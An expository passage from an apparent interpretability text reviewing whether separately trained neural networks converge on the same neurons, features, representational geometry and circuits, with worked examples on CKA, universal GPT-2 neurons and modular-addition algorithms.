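Predictions from different seeds converged again faster in larger networks, while in the smallest networks they ended up about as far apart as they had started. They were most similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". For rare words, they ended up further apart than before training, when every seed gave all tokens equal probability. The measurements cover only 4,662 tokens of English text and five of the ten seeds. One of those five, seed 3, was an outlier at the largest size, so networks of that size might look somewhat more consistent without it.

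### Why neuron 12 is not neuron 12

All these comparisons are of networks' outputs. Comparing their internals is harder because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron 1 has input weights (2, −1), neuron 2 has (−1, 1), and both replace negative totals with zero. The output is 5 times neuron 1's activation plus 3 times neuron 2's.

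In a network with two hidden neurons, neuron 1 has input weights (2, −1) and an output weight of 5, and neuron 2 has input weights (−1, 1) and an output weight of 3. For inputs of 3 and 1, neuron 1 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Neuron 2 gets a total of −3 + 1 = −2, which is negative, so its activation is 0. The output is 5 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 25. If the two neurons are swapped along with all their weights, the activations become 0 and 5, and the output is 3 × 0 + 5 × 5 = 25 again. The two networks give the same output for every input, although neuron 1 computes a different function of the inputs in each.

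Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. Even a layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and training doesn't favour any of them. The order a network ends up with depends on its random starting weights, so neuron 12 in one run is no more likely to correspond to neuron 12 in another run than to any other neuron in the same layer.

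The symmetry also complicates the averaging test. Averaging the two networks above gives both hidden neurons input weights of (0.5, 0) and an output weight of 4. For the same inputs, the output is then 4 × 1.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 12 instead of 25. A barrier between two networks might therefore mean only that their neurons are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could before blending the weights. For copies that started from identical weights, this did not lower the barrier. They conclude that the copies had probably learned to compute different things, although a better matching method might still find an order that removes the barrier.

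### Matching neurons by their activations

Researchers can match neurons between two networks by running both on the same inputs and finding neurons that respond alike. They record the activations of every neuron in the chosen layer and calculate the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, as they do when matching SAE latents, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They can't compare directions by cosine similarity, as they can for two SAEs trained on one network, because each coordinate of a direction corresponds to a neuron, and the neurons are in a different order in each network.

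One-to-one matching assumes that each neuron has a counterpart and pairs it with another neuron even if it has none, so a researcher has to check how strong each correlation is, preferably on inputs she didn't use for the matching. The method also fails when two networks mix the same information differently across their neurons. Suppose network A has one neuron for cats and one for cars, and their activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In network B, one neuron computes the sum of these activations and the other computes the difference. B contains the same information, but no neuron in B has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in A.

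### Centred kernel alignment

A researcher can avoid matching neurons altogether by comparing how the two networks arrange a set of inputs. If one network responds similarly to two photographs, does the other? Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), turns this question into a number. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other network. *RL's Razor* (2025) writes the calculation as

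K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ, H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

CKA = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ ‖HLH‖)

Each entry of K measures how similar the first network's activations are for a pair of inputs, and L does the same for the second network. I is the identity matrix, and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying by H on both sides is equivalent to subtracting each neuron's average activation before computing the similarities. The angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖·‖ is the square root of that sum when a matrix is paired with itself. The result is 1 if the two matrices are proportional after this subtraction, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

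Neurons appear only inside K and L, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter, and the two networks can have different numbers of them. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that rotating the space of activations or scaling it uniformly also leaves CKA unchanged, but that some other linear transformations change it.

This makes CKA useful for comparing layers but a poor guide to single neurons. The two networks with cat and car neurons have a CKA of exactly 1, since taking the sum and difference only rotates and scales the activations. A high CKA therefore doesn't show that a neuron found in one network exists in the other.

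CKA also depends mostly on the activations that vary most. Suppose two networks share one neuron, whose activation has a variance of 100, and each has a second neuron with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Half the neurons have no counterpart, but CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999. A rare or weak feature could be missing from one network with almost no effect on the score.

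CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are many more neurons than inputs. In a space with very many dimensions, random patterns of activity are almost perpendicular to each other. K and L then both have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so CKA comes out close to 1 even for two unrelated networks. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias. The problem is a particular risk in comparisons with brains, because neuroscientists can often show an animal or a person only a limited number of stimuli.

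### Networks as experimental subjects

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used a similar method from neuroscience to measure how much networks differ internally. Many neuroscientists use image classifiers as models of the visual cortex and often analyse only one trained network. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten instances of the same classifier on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. All ten were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate.

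One study compared networks trained with different random seeds. It recorded each layer's activations for 1,000 test images and measured the difference in activations between every pair of images, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. The squared correlation between two networks' distances gives the share of variance they have in common. This share was high in the first layer and fell steadily with depth, to 44% in the last layer. Networks trained on completely different photographs of the same ten categories differed by about as much as those trained with different seeds.

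The 44% depends partly on how Mehrer and colleagues measured distance. They used one minus the correlation between two activity patterns, as neuroscientists usually do. With straight-line distance, the shared variance in the last layer was 74%. Shared variance also fell with depth for every other measure they tried. In a second small classifier, it fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists often compare with the brain, it fell as low as 62%, then rose to 84% in the second-to-last layer.

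Most of the differences between networks were within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between these averages, the distances in the last layers of the ten networks shared 88% of their variance. For example, the networks represented cats and trucks as similarly far apart, but differed in which cats they represented as alike. This makes sense because their task rewards a network for separating the categories but not for arranging the pictures inside them in any particular way. Dropout reduced the differences between networks but did not eliminate them.

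A researcher who studies one network can therefore be more confident about how it separates categories than about how it arranges pictures within a category, at least in classifiers like these. If she finds that one architecture matches brain recordings better than another, the difference may also come from the two instances she happened to train, and testing more images will not rule this out.

Mehrer and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists treat networks as they treat animals or human volunteers, by training a group of instances and testing whether a result holds across the group. The number of instances needed depends on the claim, but the statistics must account for the variation between them. The same applies to interpretability research when a claim is about an architecture or training method, not just one set of weights.

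## Do separately trained networks learn the same neurons and features?

Networks trained from different seeds arrange their representations of inputs in broadly similar ways, but most neurons in one network have no close counterpart in another. The evidence is less clear for features that involve many neurons, because the methods for finding them can give partly different results each time they are run, even on the same network.

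### The universality hypothesis

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet from different initial weights in *Convergent Learning*, which they called an initial investigation. The networks had an architecture close to AlexNet's, and their accuracies were between 58.6% and 58.9%. They might have reached this accuracy by learning the same features, which Li and colleagues called convergent learning, or by learning different features that worked equally well. To find out, the researchers matched neurons in the same layer across networks by their activations on ImageNet's validation images.

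Some neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network. Others had none, even by the modest standard of a correlation above 0.5:

| Layer | Neurons in one network with no counterpart in another |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

One-to-one matching may make networks look more different than they are. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, one of the six ends up with an unrelated partner. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty for using many neurons. They could predict a neuron fairly well from an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks span the same space using different bases, like the latents of the two SAEs in the earlier example.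 In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why. The networks may have learned different things there, or the method may have missed the correspondence.

Five years later, Olah and colleagues made universality the last of three "deliberately speculative" claims in *Zoom In*. They compared these with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong. Their evidence included curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which may help a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They saw both kinds of neuron in several architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They suspected the hypothesis was true, but said simple visual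 features might be an exception.

They also explained why correlated neurons are not enough to prove universality. A neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies could be highly correlated because they respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to work out exactly what a feature responds to in one network, and then show that the same feature forms in many others. If universality holds, they suggested, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up what they find in each new network. If it is mostly false, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that these don't change every year.

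### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether separately trained language models learn the same individual neurons. They compared networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds, because they expected larger differences between networks to make the neurons less similar. They used five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models that other researchers had trained, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens.

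For each neuron i in the first instance, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of tens of thousands of candidates will show some correlation by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess correlation of i = average over m of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j′ ρ(i, j′)]

Here m is one of the other four instances, ρ is the correlation, and j is any neuron in m. The baseline uses j′, a random mixture of all the neurons in one layer of m. These mixtures contain much the same information as the neurons themselves, but there is no reason to expect any of them to match neuron i in particular. If i has a best correlation of 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures in every instance, its excess correlation is 0.6. If the mixtures reach 0.5, the excess is only 0.3, so real neurons have a smaller advantage over arbitrary directions in matching i.

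Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they said no threshold is right in principle. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, a difference they could not explain. Larger networks may have fewer universal neurons, but three architectures are too few to tell.

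These few neurons are unusual in other ways. They are inactive on most tokens and occasionally respond very strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single specific thing. The activations of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues could sort many of the universal neurons into families:

- The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal neuron that responds to that letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.
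- Others respond to the previous token (for example, if it contains a comma), to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals.
- Some respond to a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens. One neuron raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seem to control how confident the network's predictions are. When they fixed one of these at higher values, the predictions became less certain, but the order of the most likely tokens hardly changed.

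In all five instances of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that suppress tokens take over near the end. This finding is based on the weights of all the neurons, not just the universal ones. A kind of neuron can therefore recur reliably in the same part of each network even though most individual neurons have no counterpart in the other networks.

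Despite the low percentages, the networks may have learned the same features and mixed them differently across their neurons, as in the earlier example of cats and cars. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They see universality mainly as a way to find the exceptions, because neurons that recur across seeds are more often interpretable.

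### When universal neurons appear

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) measured how the share of universal neurons changes during training. It compared a reference instance of GPT-2 small with each of four others at checkpoints a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. With a threshold of 0.5, 4.74% of neurons were universal at the first checkpoint, 5.56% at the second and 5.71% at the third. The trend was the same at stricter and looser thresholds.

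More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while the middle layers were less stable. So most universal neurons had formed by the first quarter of training, but Nandan and colleagues had no earlier checkpoint to show when. Some of the neurons that stopped counting as universal may have changed very little, because a fall in excess correlation from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to exclude a neuron.

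Nandan and colleagues then set neurons to zero to see how much the networks depend on them. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. Zeroing all the others, about 95% of the total, reportedly made little difference. If this is right, GPT-2 small hardly depends on most of its neurons. That would be so surprising that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result, preferably with random groups of non-universal neurons the same size as the universal group.

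### Comparing features between networks

Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over several neurons. Researchers can use cosine similarity to match latents from two autoencoders trained on the same network. This doesn't work for two different networks, because their neurons are in a different order and may differ in number. A layer of Pythia-70M, for example, has activations with 512 dimensions, compared with 768 in Pythia-160M.

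Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this in two steps. They first gave both networks the same text and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with it. This requires networks that split text into the same tokens. They then checked whether the paired latents had similar geometric relations in the two networks. Similar relations would mean, for example, that if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one network, their partners' directions are close together in the other.

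They used two measures that don't change when either space is rotated. SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each set of latents and then applies canonical correlation analysis, the method that Safaie and colleagues used to compare monkeys. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between latents in one network with those in the other, much as Mehrer and colleagues did with distances between images.

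Neither score means much by itself, so Lan and colleagues also paired the same latents at random. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the much lower RSA score suggests that the exact distances agree only weakly. Scores were highest in the middle layers and not significant in the first.

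Groups of latents with related meanings often matched too. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Latents for countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but 0.39 between two Gemma models, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs.

These scores describe only the latents that remained after filtering. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of two Llama models. Random pairing is a fair test of whether the remaining latents correspond, but it doesn't test the removed pairs. Lan and colleagues describe the features as "weakly universal"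 and note that many latents are found in only one SAE.

Some of these unmatched latents may represent features that only one network has. Others may be unmatched because the second SAE happened not to learn them, since Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents recurred when they trained two SAEs on the same network. The agreement between SAEs trained on one network is therefore an upper reference point for comparing SAEs across networks, and random pairing gives a lower one.

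### Similar structure across four seeds

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) looked for similarity at a larger scale than single neurons or latents. The study used a very small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each, trained four times with different initial weights and data orders. For each head and each token in a text, the researchers estimated a susceptibility. This is negative if small changes to the head's weights that make the network worse overall also tend to make that token harder to predict, relative to other tokens. A negative value means that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value means that it hinders the prediction.

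Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang, Baker and colleagues plotted the tokens in two dimensions from these values using UMAP, a program designed to keep nearby points together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape, with tokens of the same type in bands. Words that repeat an earlier sequence lay along one side and the ends of words along the other. Spaces that follow other spaces formed a separate "fin", which led the researchers to suspect that the network counts spaces.

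The same kinds of token occupied similar places in all four instances, although different heads were responsible. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that each head's role is partly accidental, while the overall organisation follows to some degree from the architecture and data.

But they analysed only one of the four seeds in detail and judged the resemblance of the others largely by eye. Unlike the studies of neurons and SAEs, theirs has no score for the similarity between seeds and no baseline for how alike the shapes would look by chance. A single direction, which mainly reflects whether the heads on average help or oppose a token, accounts for about 95% of the variation in the main network. Part of the resemblance could therefore come from some tokens being easier to predict than others in every instance. UMAP can also distort large distances. Nobody knows whether larger networks have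 a similar structure.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network learned from pictures and the other from text. The hypothesis is that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and its name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

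To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures with captions. The vision model processes the pictures and the language model processes the captions. For each picture, the researcher lists the k other pictures whose activations are closest to its own, then does the same with the captions. The score is the average overlap between the lists:

overlap = (1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

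where n is the number of picture–caption pairs and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for pair i. If k is 10 and the lists have three items in common on average, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that vision and language models measure distances between inputs more similarly as the models get larger.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Width contributes because the upward bias in CKA described earlier grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and n the number of inputs. Depth contributes because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores to choose from and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to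 get a high score by chance. Neighbour overlap depends much less on width. Its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), or 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, however many neurons there are.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score:

1. Calculate the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each picture has the wrong caption, and repeat the whole calculation.
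3. Shuffle many times, and find a threshold c that these chance scores rarely exceed.
4. If the real score s is below c, replace it with zero. Otherwise, replace it with (s − c)/(s_max − c), where s_max is the highest possible score.

For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

After calibration, CKA and similar measures of overall geometry mostly stopped rising with network size. Neighbour overlap stayed well above chance, but the distances between neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks increasingly place the same inputs near each other but not at the same distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that a network's performance is linked to its similarity to other networks only when similarity is measured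 by neighbour overlap.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think this goes too far. They show that calibrating the maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the chance level of that maximum depends on how many dimensions each network effectively uses. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual networks. When they calibrated scores at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

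Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger collections of inputs, and took this as a sign that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues also re-examined this finding. When they increased k, the number of neighbours compared, in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests. Keeping k at 10 makes the test stricter as the collection grows. The ten nearest neighbours of a dog in a thousand photographs may be assorted dogs, while in a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose.

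Other critics accept that representations are similar but reject what Huh and colleagues infer from this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the "reality" in Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is a probability distribution over events in the world, which is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, does it represent horses, or horses-or-dark-cows? Correlations between networks can't settle this, because two networks could make the same mistake. Olah and colleagues' example of fur and dogs' bodies shows a similar problem for single neurons.

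### Similar geometry without the same features

Even if networks converge on a common geometry, they may not have the same neurons or features. As in the cat and car example, rotating a layer's activations changes what each neuron responds to but leaves CKA at 1. Neighbour overlap also stays at 1, because rotation doesn't change the distances between the activations for different inputs.

Like CKA, neighbour overlap can fail to detect that one network lacks a rare feature. Suppose two networks give each of 1,000 photographs the same ten nearest neighbours. One network then loses a feature that is active on only two photographs, and those two move to a completely different place. Their neighbour lists no longer match, which lowers the overlap by 0.002. They also disappear from the lists of about 20 other photographs. Each of those lists loses one of its ten entries, which lowers the overlap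 by roughly another 0.002, to about 0.996.

Two networks can also have matching neurons but different geometry. Suppose every neuron in one network has a perfectly correlated partner in the other, but one neuron's activations are a hundred times larger in the second network. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so all the neurons still match. But distances between inputs in the second network depend almost entirely on that one neuron, so the two networks' geometries may be very different.

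*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes the difference to the methods' assumptions. Methods that compare geometry usually treat two representations as equivalent if one is a shifted, scaled or rotated version of the other, so no direction is special. Dictionary methods such as SAEs assume that each input involves only a few concepts, which makes some directions special. Evidence that two networks have the same geometry therefore doesn't show that they have the same special directions, or that an SAE will find them.

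Lan and colleagues suggest that if two networks' feature spaces have a similar shape, researchers could learn a map between them and use it to transfer a steering vector, which is a direction added to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Labels for one network's individual neurons would mostly be useless in the other, and a map that works well on average could still be wrong for a rare feature. A researcher who cares about a particular feature has to look for it in each network and test it there with an intervention.

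## Do separately trained networks learn the same circuits?

Networks trained separately on the same task often use the same general method, but they may carry it out with different components, and they can follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how much detail a researcher includes when describing them. This is easiest to see in simple arithmetic, where researchers can check a circuit against known mathematics.

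### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In the usual experiment, a small network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1, where n is often a prime such as 59. It has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by n.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer (a network built around attention heads, like GPT-2) does this:

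1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πfa/n, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The frequency f is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go around the circle.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying these values, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

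On the 12-hour clock with f = 1, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

With only one frequency, the right answer scores just slightly higher than its neighbours. For n = 59 and f = 1, it scores 1 and they score 0.994. If the network adds the scores for a second frequency, such as f = 10, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.80. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies.

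### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the clock algorithm and reports that very similar networks often prefer another one, the pizza algorithm. A pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. For f = 1, this midpoint is

cos(π(a − b)/n) × (cos(π(a + b)/n), sin(π(a + b)/n))

When numbers are placed around a circle, as on a clock, all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and so do 1 and 1. The midpoint of the first pair lies towards 7, and the midpoint of the second is at 1, directly opposite. The lines for different sums cut the circle into slices, and the network can find the sum from the line that the midpoint is on.

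The factor in front depends on the difference between a and b, so the signal is weak or absent for some pairs. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line and therefore can't single one out. A prime n has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. A second copy of the algorithm with another frequency can help because it places the same two numbers at different angles. The networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* often contained several imperfect copies in parallel.

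Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers changed network width and attention strength. Accuracy and a shared task are therefore not enough to determine the algorithm. Because both changes were to the architecture, the result doesn't show that a new seed alone would switch a network from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They start with single neurons, whose response usually varies with the input number as a wave of a single frequency.

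Suppose n is 66 and a neuron has a frequency of 11. Its response repeats every six numbers, so it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6. A set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, such as 6, is called a coset. Knowing which cosets contain an answer can be enough to find it. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees only one such number, because 91 is 7 × 13 and these factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

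A prime such as 67 can't be split up like this. But a neuron with a frequency of 11 responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12 (1, 0.996 and 0.98). McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency roughly identifies the group the answer belongs to, and several frequencies together leave only one good candidate. They call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, and show that it describes both clocks and pizzas.

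They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m frequencies chosen at random, the total score of a candidate answer k is

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf_ℓ(k − a − b)/n)

where the sum is over the m frequencies f_ℓ. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough when n = 59 and nine when n = 5,900, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of n. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew at about this rate.

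McCracken and colleagues tested their account on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, using many seeds, training settings and values of n. They replaced neurons' responses with fitted waves, and in most cases the networks remained just as accurate. When n was 66, networks of every architecture were more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the theorem.

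Some differences remain unexplained. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the input use all roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a layer or a learned encoding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. In deeper transformers, they also needed more complicated waves to describe many neurons after the first layer.

McCracken and colleagues are more tentative about other tasks. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of all ways to reorder a list, where two reorderings are combined by doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn a generalised form of the clock algorithm for any group, and applied it to both examples. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later re-examined networks that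 had learned to combine reorderings, and concluded that the networks use cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition themselves and rely on Stander and colleagues' interpretation for reorderings.

Whether networks agree on modular addition therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level of description | Do separately trained networks agree? |
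|---|---|
| Weights and the order of neurons | No |
| Frequencies | Partly, as the choice varies between runs |
| How the network combines a and b | Not always, as both clocks and pizzas occur, sometimes in one network |
| Overall algorithm | Yes, in the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |

Broader descriptions fit more networks. "Outputs the correct remainder" fits every accurate network but doesn't explain how any of them works. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem gives a partial explanation, which would be false for a network that had memorised a table of answers. But it omits details that some researchers need. To predict which inputs a network handles worst, a researcher needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, and editing the network requires knowing its frequencies.

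### Where the heads are

No known theorem describes how a language model ought to complete a sentence, so researchers compare circuits by their effects. They can look for attention heads that have the same function in each network and check whether these are in the same place. A head's number within its layer is as arbitrary as a neuron's, so matching heads should share a number across seeds only by chance. The layer is more informative, because layers run in a fixed order and a head can use only what earlier layers have computed.

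Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a network choose between the meanings of a word. For example, the word before "lamb" shows that it is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the word's meanings were in 504 such pairs of sentences. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the network's representations of the ambiguous word in each pair, and how well this distance predicted the ratings.

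In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, the distances explained only 15% of the variation in the ratings. Most of the network's ability to distinguish meanings appeared within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Over the same period, two heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling such heads weakened this ability.

Rivière and Trott report that they reproduced their analyses of Pythia-14M's development across all of its random seeds, including the nine additional runs in PolyPythias, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of the original run. But recurrence across seeds doesn't show that the heads use context in a general way, and they may do something narrower than their label suggests. In the original Pythia-14M, their behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the sentence, such as putting "kind of" between the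 two words or using a verb as the clue.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared locations more precisely in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They studied OpenAI's original GPT-2 small and five networks with the same architecture, which Stanford researchers had trained with one recipe but different seeds. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' study of Mary and John. Each of the six networks ranked the right name above the wrong one in at least 98.9% of the prompts.

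In each of the five networks, one pair of heads was enough to determine which name the network preferred. One head was always in layer 8, and the other was in layer 10 in four networks and layer 9 in the fifth. The heads' numbers differed, as expected, but their similar layers suggest that all five networks organise the task similarly. The test does not show whether the heads in layers 9 and 10 do the same thing.

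### How many heads does a network need?

He and colleagues found these pairs with interchange interventions. The base and source prompts differed only in which of the two names was repeated, so the right answers also differed. An intervention on a set of heads succeeded if the network then preferred the source prompt's answer. They define the circuit size as

M_τ = the number of heads in the smallest set S with μ_S > τ

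where μ_S is the share of interventions on S that succeed and τ is a threshold chosen by the researcher.

This definition of a circuit is much narrower than the one Wang and colleagues used. They looked for every part of the network involved in the task and found 26 heads, whereas He and colleagues leave the rest of the network running normally and look for the smallest number of heads that can switch the answer. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small that number is three, and all three are among the four steering heads Wang and colleagues found.

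They first applied the definition to 30 much smaller recurrent networks they had trained, which read their input one symbol at a time and keep a running summary in hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and learned to output whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. For the intervention, they ran a network on three symbols of one string, replaced the values of some hidden units with those from a run on another string, and then gave the network three more symbols. There are only 512 possible combinations, so He and colleagues could test them all on every set of units. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but at a threshold of 0.9, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

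For the language models, they tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, and also every single head and every pair among all 144 heads:

| Network | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
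| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |
| OpenAI's original | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 (among the 14 heads) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

The best pairs of heads in the five seeds succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so the number of heads a seed needs depends on the threshold. All five need two heads at a threshold of 0.9, which makes the circuit seem to replicate perfectly, but two of them need three at 0.95, which makes it seem to vary. Neither impression is very accurate, because the networks are the same at both thresholds.

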